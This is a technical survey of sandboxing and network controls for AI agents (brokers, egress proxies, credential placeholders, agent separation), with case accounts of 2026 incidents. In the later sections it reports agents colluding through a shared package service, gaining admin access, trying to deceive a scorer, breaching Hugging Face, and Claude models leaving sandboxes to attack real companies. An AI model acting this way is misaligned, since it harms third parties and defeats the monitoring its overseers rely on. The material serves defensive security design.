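Commey traces many of these failures to checks that approve a name without confirming what it leads to. A harmless-looking file name, for example, may lead to a protected file. In his alternative, the agent can't directly open any files, even in its own workspace, and must send every request to a separate program called a broker. The broker works out which file or program the request would really affect, decides whether to allow it, and checks again at the moment of use. Only two of the 74 attacks succeeded against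 this system, both by disguising a secret in traffic to a permitted destination. The system blocked 58 and held 14 for a person to review, including five of the eight that planted files for other software to run.

The agent's own process also needs to be confined. When Commey kept the broker but removed the sandbox around the agent, all ten attacks that bypassed the broker succeeded. The agent could approve its own request and remove entries from the audit log.

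A request that did no work took 4 milliseconds to pass through the broker, and starting a Python program took 26.4 milliseconds instead of 8.0. A bigger drawback is the loss of function. The system completed 43 of 46 individual operations but only four of seven whole workflows, partly because it stops programs from starting other programs, which build tools routinely do. The security results come from a favourable setting, since Commey wrote both the attacks and the defence, and ran scripted attacks on one small project. While preparing the tests, he found eight flaws in his own system, seven of them mismatches between names and objects.

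The protection also relies on a list of files that known tools execute, and someone has to extend the list whenever a new tool executes other files. No such list can cover a test or build script that the agent has a legitimate reason to edit, so either a person has to review the change before running the script, or the developer has to run it in a sandbox as well.

Commey's system allows an agent to make some changes to configuration files after a person reviews them, while NVIDIA wants developers to make such changes by hand, with no option to approve the agent's version. NVIDIA's rule is less convenient, but it doesn't depend on a tired reviewer noticing one dangerous line.

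### A hardened sandbox on Kubernetes

Kubernetes is software that runs containers across a group of machines, which engineers call a cluster. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, sets out a reference architecture for agents that help to operate such clusters. These agents sometimes write scripts to diagnose a fault. The scripts run in a separate sandbox, and each of its settings limits a particular failure:

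| Setting | Failure it limits |
|---|---|
| Its own kernel, through gVisor or a lightweight VM | A script exploits a bug in the host's kernel and takes over the machine |
| No service-account token, the credential Kubernetes normally gives a container | A script uses the credential to issue commands to the cluster |
| An unprivileged user who can't gain further privileges | A script changes system settings, or has administrator rights if it escapes |
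| A read-only root file system, with a small scratch folder for work | A script replaces system programs with altered ones |
| Limits on processor time, memory and storage | A runaway script starves other work on the machine |
| A software image fixed by its cryptographic fingerprint | Someone substitutes a modified image |
| One sandbox per session | Data or malicious files from one session reach the next |

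Suppose injected text leads the agent to write a script that looks for the token and then attacks the kernel. The script finds no token, and a monitoring tool kills any process that tries to open the token's usual location. If the script still attacks the kernel, it reaches the sandbox's own kernel first. The sandbox has no outside network access, so the script can't download more tools or send out what it finds. The main remaining risk is a flaw in gVisor or the VM software.

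The agent itself runs elsewhere in the cluster. It can reach Kubernetes' control interface only through a gateway, so the settings in the table confine its scripts rather than the agent.

This walkthrough is theoretical. Podala Narasimha reports no attack tests or performance measurements and says that the design still needs them. The amount of setup work depends on the cloud provider. In late 2026, Google offered a managed sandbox based on gVisor, and Microsoft offered one based on lightweight VMs. Amazon's Kubernetes service had no managed equivalent, so its customers had to install and patch the isolation software themselves.

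### Developers' own computers

Many coding agents run on laptops, where no platform team chooses the settings. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Twenty-six of the 68 (38.2%) currently ran their agents in an isolated environment, seven had stopped doing so, and 35 had never done so. Prasakis thinks the true share is probably much lower, because he recruited respondents through his own contacts and technical communities, and about a third of the agent users worked in security.

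Some of the other 61.8% still had some confinement. Seven of the 35 who had never used a separate sandbox said that the one built into their agent was sufficient, though Commey's results suggest that they may be trusting it too much. The most common reason for never using a separate sandbox, which 21 of the 35 gave, was that they had never considered it.

Of the 33 current and former users, eight complained of having to set up their tools again, eight of network problems and seven of difficulty sharing files. Only four mentioned slowness. In this small, informal sample, inconvenience was a bigger obstacle than the slowdown that researchers usually measure.

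Prasakis built SideKernel to remove these inconveniences. It is a microVM for Macs that starts with a short command, opens the developer's current folder and brings in the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A program on the host adds the login credentials to the agent's requests so the credentials don't stay inside the VM. Prasakis compared SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes on 23 tests of whether each had a built-in way to do something, such as pasting an image or keeping installed software after a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19, and the other three passed 12.

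Prasakis designed, built and scored the system himself, and the tests measure features rather than safety or speed. SideKernel has had no formal security review. Some of its conveniences weaken the boundary. The agent can change or destroy anything in the shared folder, and the microVM does not stop an editor on the Mac from later running a file the agent left there. SideKernel also automatically makes any network service that starts inside the VM, including a malicious one, available on the Mac.

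### Discarding the sandbox after each task

A sandbox reused across tasks keeps whatever each task leaves behind. This could include a password that the next task should not see, or a malicious instruction in a notes file that could hijack the agent again a week later, after the web page it came from has gone. Starting each task from a clean copy removes these leftovers, so an attacker has to begin again. Podala Narasimha's one-session rule serves the same purpose. SideKernel starts a new VM each time, but its "save" command can undermine this protection by carrying changes into later VMs, which could include changes made by a hijacked agent.

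A clean start takes time because software and data must be loaded again. *Readie* (2026) reduces this delay by keeping snapshots of prepared environments in memory. For each script, it picks the smallest snapshot that already holds most of what the script needs, then clones an isolated container from it. In an evaluation on 15,000 scripts, this shortened both start-up and total running time.

Cloud platforms also save time by keeping environments ready, in two ways that differ greatly in security. A platform can prepare an unused sandbox before a task arrives, so the task still starts clean. It can also reuse a finished task's environment for the next task, which Niroula and colleagues describe as common practice for short cloud programs. For agents, reuse would bring back the leftovers that discarding the environment was meant to remove.

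Deleting a sandbox doesn't undo anything the agent has already sent out or written to a shared folder. Sandlock can hold an agent's file changes separately until the task ends, so someone can inspect them before keeping or deleting them. Deleting the sandbox also destroys any evidence inside it, so records that investigators may need have to be stored elsewhere first.

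## Controlling an agent's network connections and credentials

Even a well-isolated agent has to communicate with the outside. A coding agent needs to reach its model, which usually runs in another company's data centre, and it may also need to download software and read bug reports. NVIDIA's AI Red Team gives two reasons for controlling this outgoing traffic, known as egress. A hijacked agent can send out source code and passwords, and an attacker can use an outgoing connection to operate the agent's machine remotely. The usual control is to block every destination that isn't on an allowlist. This only works if the agent can't bypass the software that enforces the list.

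### The path of one request

Suppose a coding agent wants to read a bug report on GitHub, a website where developers store and discuss code. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* explains how OpenShell, the company's open-source software for running agents, handles such a request:

1. The agent's software asks the operating system for a connection to GitHub. A small program in the sandbox intercepts the request and forwards it to the supervisor, which runs outside the sandbox.
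2. The supervisor compares the request with the operator's policy. It refuses the connection unless an entry matches the destination, the port and the program that asked.
3. The supervisor looks up the site's network address itself, because a lookup by the agent would be another message leaving the sandbox.
4. The supervisor reads the web request and checks its method, meaning the kind of action it asks for. GET fetches something, while POST and DELETE usually create or remove something.
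5. The supervisor opens its own connection to GitHub, adds the real credential and sends the request.
6. The supervisor relays GitHub's reply to the agent, which never has a direct connection to the site.

Intermediaries of this kind, called proxies, are common in company networks. Often only a setting on the computer directs programs to the proxy. Most programs follow the setting, but an agent can write one that ignores it and connects directly. OpenShell does not rely on this setting. When it runs an agent in a Docker container, for example, it switches off the container's networking and leaves only a private channel to the supervisor, so a program that ignores the proxy setting has no other route. On Kubernetes, blocking other routes depends on a network plug-in that the operator supplies, and NVIDIA tells operators to verify that the plug-in enforces the restrictions.

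The supervisor also has to run where the agent can't tamper with it. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes an earlier design in which the supervisor ran inside each sandbox and started the agent as a restricted process. An agent that escaped those restrictions would have been in the same sandbox as the supervisor, which checked its requests and handled its credentials. Newer versions put the supervisor in a separate container or virtual machine.

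In *Airlock: Robust Sandboxing and Governance of Rogue Agents*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) separate OpenShell's supervisor from the agent further by running each in its own confidential VM, so that even an agent in full control of its VM's kernel can't change the policy. (This Airlock is unrelated to the fault-containment system of the same name.) In their tests, data passed between the agent and the supervisor 51% to 70% more slowly than when both ran in the same VM. They expect this to have little effect on typical agent tasks. The figures are approximate because no processor with the required features was on sale, so they tested on a development board that imitated one.

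### Placeholders instead of credentials

Many sites require an access token, a string of characters that serves as a password for software. A hijacked agent that can read a token can send it to an attacker, who can use it from any computer, even after the operator deletes the sandbox. Credential substitution prevents this by giving the agent a placeholder and keeping the real token with the supervisor.

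In *Tracekit Box*, the operator ties each token to exact site names and to one header, a labelled field at the top of a web request. The agent puts a placeholder where the token would normally go, and its software works as usual. A proxy on the host swaps in the real token if the site and header are both correct. On traffic that it can read, the proxy blocks the placeholder anywhere else and removes the real token from replies, in case a site repeats it. If the agent posts its placeholder on a public page, whoever finds it can't use it, because no site accepts it.

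Substitution fails if the agent can find another copy of the token. *Tracekit Box* therefore leaves common credential files out of the workspace and won't start a job if any workspace file contains a protected token's value. A site might also return the token in a form the proxy doesn't recognise. To reduce the risk of leaks through replies, Abdollahi and colleagues suggest using credentials that work only for a particular client, or that prove possession of a key without sending it.

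These controls don't stop the agent from misusing requests that the policy allows. If the policy allows DELETE requests and the token can delete a project, a hijacked agent can delete the project without seeing the token.

The attacker loses some freedom because every misuse now has to go through the supervisor while the agent is running. To limit the damage further, the operator needs a token that has few permissions and expires quickly. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that IBM's credential manager, HashiCorp Vault, can issue short-lived credentials for agents in OpenShell.

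### OpenShell

NVIDIA launched OpenShell's current platform on 28 September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), the company said that reports of agents escaping test environments had helped drive its development. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes four components. A sandbox confines the agent, and a supervisor checks the agent's outgoing requests. A gateway manages the policies of many sandboxes. A policy prover uses formal logic to check whether a policy could permit an action beyond the operator's limits, and if so, gives an example.

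The platform also has an optional hardware monitor called Sentry, which runs on a separate processor between the agent and its model. NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to cross the software boundary. Many organisations that could use the free software can't use Sentry, because it requires particular NVIDIA hardware.

OpenShell blocks every connection the operator hasn't listed. Its rules can limit access to each destination to particular programs. In an example from NVIDIA, Python's package installer, pip, can reach the package index but not GitHub, while other programs can reach GitHub but not the index. Operators can change network rules and credentials while the agent runs, but OpenShell locks file and process restrictions when the sandbox starts.

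Two of the defaults are looser than an operator might expect. If a policy entry does not name a web protocol, the supervisor allows any method at that destination. If the entry does have method rules, the supervisor logs violations but still forwards the requests. NVIDIA recommends starting this way to find mistakes in the rules, then switching to enforcement. If the operator forgets to switch, forbidden requests such as deletions will continue to go through.

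When an agent asks for an unlisted site, OpenShell blocks the request and shows it to the operator. If the operator approves the site, the agent can keep using it until someone destroys the sandbox. This conflicts with advice from NVIDIA's own Red Team to require a separate approval for every exception.

NVIDIA tested this process with agents that tried to get write access to a protected GitHub project. Biometric Update reports that an AI reviewer made 416 decisions over ten half-hour sessions and two sessions of two hours each. It wrongly approved one proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the project.

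The sessions totaled nine hours, so the reviewer made a decision every 78 seconds on average. At that pace, a person would probably start approving without looking. An error rate of one in 416 is low, but an attacker may need only one success. The proposal was also malformed, so its rejection is weak evidence that OpenShell would reject a well-formed policy with the same mistake. NVIDIA tested its own product, with one kind of target.

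Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents* reports a claim that OpenShell and Sentry together could have prevented the intrusion into Hugging Face. This is possible, but it would have depended on which services OpenAI's policy let the agents contact and whether those services had flaws.

### Tracekit Box

The microVMs in *Tracekit Box* have no network card. Each can communicate with the outside only through a few channels to a program on the host. Before a command starts or a connection opens, the host program requests a decision from a separate component, the signer, which also keeps a signed record of its decisions. If the signer stops responding, the host program blocks all further commands and connections.

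A request for an unlisted site waits up to two minutes for a person on the host to approve it. By default, the approval covers only that connection, which is closer to the Red Team's advice than OpenShell's approach is. The agent's edits leave the VM as a patch, a list of changes that the signer checks file by file. Changes to files that control automated builds or editor tasks need the operator's explicit consent, which addresses some of the danger from files that trusted software later runs.

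All 13 of the paper's end-to-end checks passed on a real microVM, including checks that the system blocked an unlisted site, inserted a token for the right site, and blocked the placeholder in the wrong header. In a demonstration, an operator installed software and then tested the ways out of the microVM by hand. The signer ruled on seven commands and 39 connections. The system refused a request to an internal cloud service outright and refused another, to an unlisted site, after nobody approved it.

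Automated tests with malformed input found nine flaws, which the developer fixed. The most serious could have sent a real token to a site other than the one in the record. A supervisor reads input from a potentially hostile agent and holds secrets the agent lacks, so its code needs at least as much testing as the sandbox.

The paper acknowledges that nobody has tested the system by telling a capable agent to escape from it, and that the delay added by the checks has not been measured. This first version runs its VM software without the extra confinement that normally surrounds it, and the signer has to be on the same host. The system also doesn't record what programs do inside the VM unless they use one of the exits.

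*Tracekit Box* claims that, as far as its developer knows, no other agent sandbox, including OpenShell, lets the agent use credentials while keeping them out of the sandbox. NVIDIA's current documentation contradicts this, since OpenShell also gives the agent placeholders instead of the real credentials. The remaining differences are mainly in the signed record and the checks on each changed file.

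### What an allowlist leaves open

Data can leave through a permitted site. NVIDIA warns that an agent can send workspace files or its conversation history to any destination it can reach. In the model of reach, each permitted site adds an edge out of the agent's segment, and more edges may lead on from that site.

*Tracekit Box* gives the example of a package service for the Go programming language. The service fetches packages from other sites on request, so an agent that can contact only this service can still pass data to a site the operator never approved. The only remedy the paper offers is a shorter allowlist. The shared repository in the OpenAI test had a similar weakness, because one agent could leave data there for another.

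Sites that host many people's content cause a different problem, because an allowlist of site names can only permit or block a whole site. Permission to contact GitHub covers the company's own project and millions of projects that belong to others, so the allowlist can't permit uploads to the company's project while blocking uploads to an attacker's.

Operators can judge a proposed allowlist entry by who will be able to read what the agent sends there. A package index receives the names of the packages an agent requests, but an outside attacker probably can't see them. A public forum displays whatever the agent posts, so it is the riskier entry, even if both sites are reputable and the agent has an honest reason to use each.

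### Reading encrypted traffic

The supervisor must read the agent's requests to enforce rules about HTTP methods or individual projects. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a supervisor that only relays the connection can see the site's name and the port but not the request.

The supervisor reads the request by impersonating the site. It gives the agent's software a certificate that the sandbox trusts, decrypts the request, checks it, and encrypts it again for the real site. The supervisor can then let an agent read one project but block writes to another. It can also insert credentials and search for known secrets in places where they don't belong. OpenShell decrypts web traffic by default. *Tracekit Box* does so only for sites with a token attached, unless the operator chooses to inspect everything.

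Inspection breaks programs that accept only the site's own certificate, because they will not connect through the supervisor. These programs need an exception, as do services that identify their clients by certificate. In OpenShell, an exception that leaves traffic encrypted also turns off credential substitution and method rules for that destination.

The supervisor also becomes a greater security risk because it can now read everything the agent sends, including any customer data, and an attacker who takes it over gains that access. *Tracekit Box* limits one part of this risk by making its certificates valid only for the sites it needs to inspect.

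Even full inspection checks a request's form much better than its content. A supervisor can search for a token because it knows the exact value, and *Tracekit Box* also looks for several encoded versions. A supervisor has no comparable way to recognise a trade secret that the agent has summarised in its own words, so I would focus on keeping sensitive files out of the workspace before relying on a filter to stop them from leaving.

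### A policy for an agent that fixes bugs

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to fix bugs in its Python code. Software on the host copies the code into the sandbox before the job and collects the agent's edits afterwards, so that a developer can review them. The agent needs three kinds of connection:

| Purpose | Destination | Program | Permitted requests | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query the model | The model provider's server | The agent's own software | POST, only to the address that answers queries | Model key with a spending limit |
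| Install packages | The two sites of Python's public package index | pip | GET | None |
| Read bug reports | GitHub's server for automated requests | A download tool | GET, only for this project's bug reports | Token that can only read this project's bug reports |

The supervisor enforces these rules, refuses every other connection and gives the agent placeholders for the key and the token.

This policy is stricter than some published samples. The sample in NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox lets me restrict an AI agent to only git* (2026) lets two programs contact GitHub without restricting their methods, so an agent with a write token could change any project the token covers. The shop avoids this by moving code in and out through the host, so the agent never has to upload anything to GitHub.

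Suppose a stranger files a bug report containing injected instructions for the agent to send the shop's database password to a web address. The address is not on the list, so the supervisor blocks the connection. If the instructions are to post the password as a comment on GitHub instead, the supervisor blocks the POST request, and the token doesn't have permission to post comments anyway. If the instructions are to reveal the token itself, the agent has only a placeholder to reveal.

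Under this policy, a hijacked agent can still do harm in several ways, such as running up the model bill to the spending limit. The model provider also receives everything in the agent's queries, so a password left in the code may reach the provider even if nobody has attacked the agent. Developers should remove such passwords before the job starts.

The agent can also install a malicious package, because the policy approves the whole index. The package would run under the same network restrictions as the agent, but it could alter the code in the workspace. The shop could reduce this risk by running its own index of reviewed packages, though it would then have to review each new one.

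The edited code is the most serious remaining danger. A hijacked agent can add a back door to the shop's checkout page without making a forbidden connection, because its edits leave the sandbox by the intended route. If the developer misses the back door, it will run on the shop's live servers, where the agent's network policy does not apply.

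## Keeping agents apart from one another

An organisation that runs many agents usually gives each one its own sandbox but connects the sandboxes to the same supporting services. The online shop's bug-fixing agent, for example, might download packages from an index that every other agent in the company uses. If one agent can change something in a shared service and another can read the change, the two are connected, however strong their sandboxes are.

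Agents commonly share six things, and a compromised agent can affect others through each of them:

| What agents share | How one compromised agent affects another |
|---|---|
| Package store | It uploads an altered package, which another agent installs and runs |
| Cache (a store of recently fetched files) | It replaces a file, and the next agent to ask for the original gets the altered version |
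| Memory | It saves an injected instruction as a note, which another agent later follows |
| Storage | It leaves a stolen password or a harmful script in a folder that other agents use |
| Accounts and keys | Whoever takes the key from one agent can act as any agent that uses it |
| Outputs | It passes on a false result, and an agent that trusts it acts on that result |

The compromised agent can do all this without breaking out of its sandbox, because the second agent collects the altered package or planted note itself. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in which an overloaded team of agents starts producing made-up results, which other agents accept as true. One agent then picks a malicious tool, and the tool's instructions spread to a second agent that trusts the first.

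A shared channel also lets every agent use a flaw that only one of them has found. Suppose a company runs 1,200 agents, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a flaw in the company's network boundary. If the agents can't communicate, an average of 1,200 × 0.001 = 1.2 of them will find a way out. If they can all read one another's messages, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%, and then all 1,200 can use it. The average number of agents with a way out rises to about 840. It would be higher still if agents could combine partial discoveries that are useless separately.

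### The evaluation and its package service

The intrusion into Hugging Face followed a failure to keep agents apart at OpenAI between May and July 2026. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published their own findings the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

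The evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had left the usual safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. Each run had its own container with no direct internet access. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use its own copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. Many runs logged in to it with the same credential.

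Many of the tasks were probably impossible. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate from the benchmark's creators that 30% to 40% can't be solved in the intended way. Some agents also had budgets large enough to keep trying for days.

### Warnings from May to early July

The agents' channel began in training runs, before the July evaluation. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. Agents in other runs found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. The shared credential already let agents write to the service, so they did not need to exploit a software flaw.

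Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

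Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the package service and it went down. Responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken over the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement without the shared credential or the flaw that had given agents administrator access. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted some of these signals could, in hindsight, have triggered an earlier response. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise at the time that the message board existed or how much it mattered. The repair therefore addressed the takeover of the service but left agents able to communicate through it. About a day after the restart, agents had reached the internet through a different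 flaw and found another way to leave messages in the new service.

### The intrusion of 11–13 July

The main message board of the July attack started late on 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task asked for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues found that by the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

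The agents were trying to get passing scores on tasks they could not solve, and they had worked out how to generate the expected answers. OpenAI was not using a scorer that read the record of their work, but the agents believed it was and expected the scorer to reject any answer they had not earned. Many therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer, including by altering the record, and searched Hugging Face's systems for clues about how it worked.

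On 10 July, an agent found credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and posted them on the message board. The next day, agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's production systems and began running commands there. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out that day and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, after investigating it. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion with its own agents until 20 July.

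Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that were active on the message board while the attack was growing, and more than 90% of them joined it. Agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was wrong and outside their task, but joined to help the others. Messages from other agents had much the same effect as a prompt injection, although no outsider had hijacked them.

The agents also organised themselves. One with a large budget took over the founder's notes and sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents the researchers picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own task, because the results would help the rest. The researchers concluded that the group achieved things no single agent of similar ability could have, however long it ran.

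Their evidence has limits. They spent six days at OpenAI, relied on data the company supplied, and used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of about 1,300 very long transcripts. They warn that the model made mistakes and that they probably missed some. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board, so the counts are probably close. Their account of the agents' motives is less certain, particularly because OpenAI says the agents were looking for the solutions themselves rather than for clues about the scorer.

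### Which boundaries failed and which held

The agents got past most of the boundaries they are known to have tested:

| Boundary | Result |
|---|---|
| Between separate runs | Failed in May, and again on 8 July after the rebuild |
| Around the package service's administrator functions | Failed on 26 June, and again on 13 July |
| Between research containers and the internet | Blocked an agent's direct attempt on 9 July, but failed when agents went through the package service |
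| Between a sandbox and the virtual machine hosting it | Failed for two agents on 9 July |
| Between the package service and OpenAI's other research systems | Failed on 19 July |
| Around Hugging Face's production systems | Failed on 11 July, though a code change that agents proposed never reached its live software |
| Around Modal, a cloud platform | Held, according to Modal, although agents took over one customer's container on it |
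| Around OpenAI's products and customer data | Unaffected, according to OpenAI |

The network filter blocked the direct connection, as intended, but the package service could connect to the internet itself. In the model of reach, each agent had a two-edge path to the internet through the package service, and OpenAI had blocked only the one-edge path.

The failure on 19 July let agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that was supposed to detect them. On the same day, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service's cache and used it to regain administrator access. The later agents did not need to run at the same time as the agents that stole the key, or exchange messages with them.

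In another episode, agents replaced a trusted software image in the cache with one of their own. Any run that requested the original could have received the replacement, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

### OpenAI's diagnosis

OpenAI blames both its security and its models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. It says that blocking direct internet access was not enough when agents could reach the internet indirectly through shared services, and that its security controls should have been more independent of one another. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring every training and evaluation run in which models used tools.

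On alignment, OpenAI says three things combined: impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. It found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved, and that training had rewarded some agents for getting results by probing their surroundings. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit grew out of training in which agents used an official tool to cooperate.

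In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave models the instructions and surrounding software that its customers' coding agents use. The models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell to less than 1% of its earlier level in some cases. If a reduction of that size applied directly to the 700 attackers, about seven would remain. Those seven could still pass what they find to thousands of other agents if they can post it where the others will read it, so agents still need to be kept apart, even though better alignment makes them less likely to test that separation.

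OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but the tool that raised the alert on 27 June also worked, and OpenAI let the run continue.

### What OpenAI changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the evaluation and required every workload in that research environment to run in a microVM. It also cut off outgoing connections and then removed the package service from the environment. Under the new design, high-risk runs aren't allowed to reach the internet, directly or through another service. Two independent layers of controls enforce this, one at the sandbox and one across the group of machines, and workloads can't change their own network boundaries. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the remaining services.

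OpenAI also removed live internet access from the training of its most advanced models and gave them a saved copy of the web instead. On 20 September, a model got out of that environment through a misconfigured name server, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI paused this training and resumed it on 1 October after further changes. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that only authorised agents may now communicate with one another.

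Even so, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists communication across isolated tasks among the weaknesses that its testing agents found. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI had told these agents to get past its barriers, and that some passed information between isolated machines through hardware timing. This is the kind of unintended channel Lampson warned about in 1973. OpenAI added systems to detect such communication. An operator that can't accept any risk of it would have to run the agents on separate physical hardware.

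### Rules for separating agents

The main rule is that separate runs should never be able to write to the same place. Each run gets its own copy of whatever it may change, which the operator discards afterwards, as with a sandbox. This would have prevented the message board in the package service and kept the stolen key material from reaching a later run.

Services that agents share should be read-only, but this is harder to arrange than it sounds because a cache that fetches files on request changes whenever an agent uses it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents first noticed one another because the package service showed what others had fetched. In May, agents also created material on Hugging Face through a web cache that OpenAI provided for access to internet content. A safer package store holds only what staff have added in advance, has no outgoing connection, and does not show one agent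 what another has requested.

The drawback is that some agents will need a package that nobody has added. The operator should give them a way to report this and stop, because missing files and impossible tasks led OpenAI's agents to look for other routes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes "difficult tasks without a safe exit" in its explanation of the incident.

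Each run also needs its own identity, with a credential that expires when the run ends, so that the operator can see which agent wrote something and cut off that agent alone. The Australian Signals Directorate warns against sharing keys among agents, and advises that agents and services prove their identities to each other on every call. Separate identities would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the message board returned after the company had removed the shared credential, but they would probably have made the board easier to trace. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents began signing their messages cryptographically.

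Finally, the operator must be able to stop a group of agents at once. OpenAI began stopping ExploitGym runs on 19 July and reported that the research model's whole family was shut down by 23 July, but found another version still running on 29 July. It is now building tools to halt runs by workload type, agent type or task. It also expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

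There is some evidence that a group stop works. Early on 12 July, many of the agents on the message board, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because of an outside process. Activity had fallen considerably by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, although Wijk and colleagues think the lack of useful results also contributed to the decline.

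A stop command should cover every agent that could have read from the same store, not just those on the same task. The operator also has to quarantine the store, or later agents may continue what the stopped ones were doing.

### Agents that have to cooperate

One objection to these rules is that agents working as a team need shared state to track who is doing what and to pass on their results. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend dividing the team's duties into defined roles, such as orchestrator, reader and actuator, with clear boundaries and delegated authority that expires. They don't define these roles, but the names suggest that the orchestrator plans and assigns work, the reader takes in outside material, and the actuator makes changes.

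Suppose a travel company uses such a team to rebook passengers after an airline cancels a flight:

1. The reader opens one passenger's e-mail and fills in two fields, the booking number and the new flight the passenger wants. It can't change any booking.
2. Ordinary software checks that the booking belongs to the sender and that the airline offered that flight.
3. The orchestrator sees the checked fields, never the e-mail, and assigns the job.
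4. The actuator receives a credential that works for this booking only and expires within minutes. It changes the booking and reports success or failure.

The team does share state through a job list. Software outside all three agents keeps the list, lets each agent fill in only its own fields, and accepts only values of the expected kind. As in the supplier-invoice example, instructions hidden in an e-mail go no further than the reader, though a hijacked reader can still enter the wrong flight for that passenger. Starting a new reader for each e-mail prevents the error from spreading to the next e-mail.

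The orchestrator needs the tightest limits because it directs the other agents, as one agent did in the OpenAI incident by handing out assignments. In this design, the orchestrator can choose only from a fixed set of jobs and can't give the actuator access it doesn't already qualify for.

The agencies also suggest that several agents approve moderate-risk actions, and that a person also approve high-risk ones. Approval by agents is a weak safeguard if they run on the same model and read the same messages. More than 90% of the agents active on OpenAI's message board during the attack joined in, so a vote among them would probably have approved it. The figure may overstate how often agents in general would agree, since these had already chosen to use the board, but it is a good reason to have ordinary software or a person make the final check.

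Agents debugging a large program together may need to exchange long explanations and code that don't fit into fixed fields, and no simple check can tell whether an explanation contains a harmful instruction. The operator can let such a team share a workspace if it treats the team as one compromise domain, meaning a set of components that an attacker controls once they control any one of them. Nobody outside the team reads the workspace without a check, each project gets a new workspace, and a stop command halts every member. The operator also has to judge the team by its members' combined access. An agent that reads strangers' bug reports and an agent that can change the live website may each be acceptable alone, but if they share a workspace, a stranger could change the website through a bug report.

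## Testing whether isolation holds, and whether it is enough

Rules for isolating agents give little protection if the people applying them are wrong about how their systems are connected. In July 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, discovered that some of its tests of hacking ability had run with internet access while its staff believed the tests were offline.

### Tests that were not offline

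After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations across six of these runs.

Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which Claude had to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside firm, had built the test environments. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, Claude did have access, and neither company knew. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look.

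| Model | Consequence | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took credentials and reached a live database at a company that shared its name with the fictional target | Identified the company as real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems | Concluded that it was in a simulation and continued |
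| Internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

In each incident, Claude left the sandbox by an open path and used simple techniques. The incidents therefore show what can happen when nobody checks that a sandbox is closed, but not how strong a sandbox has to be.

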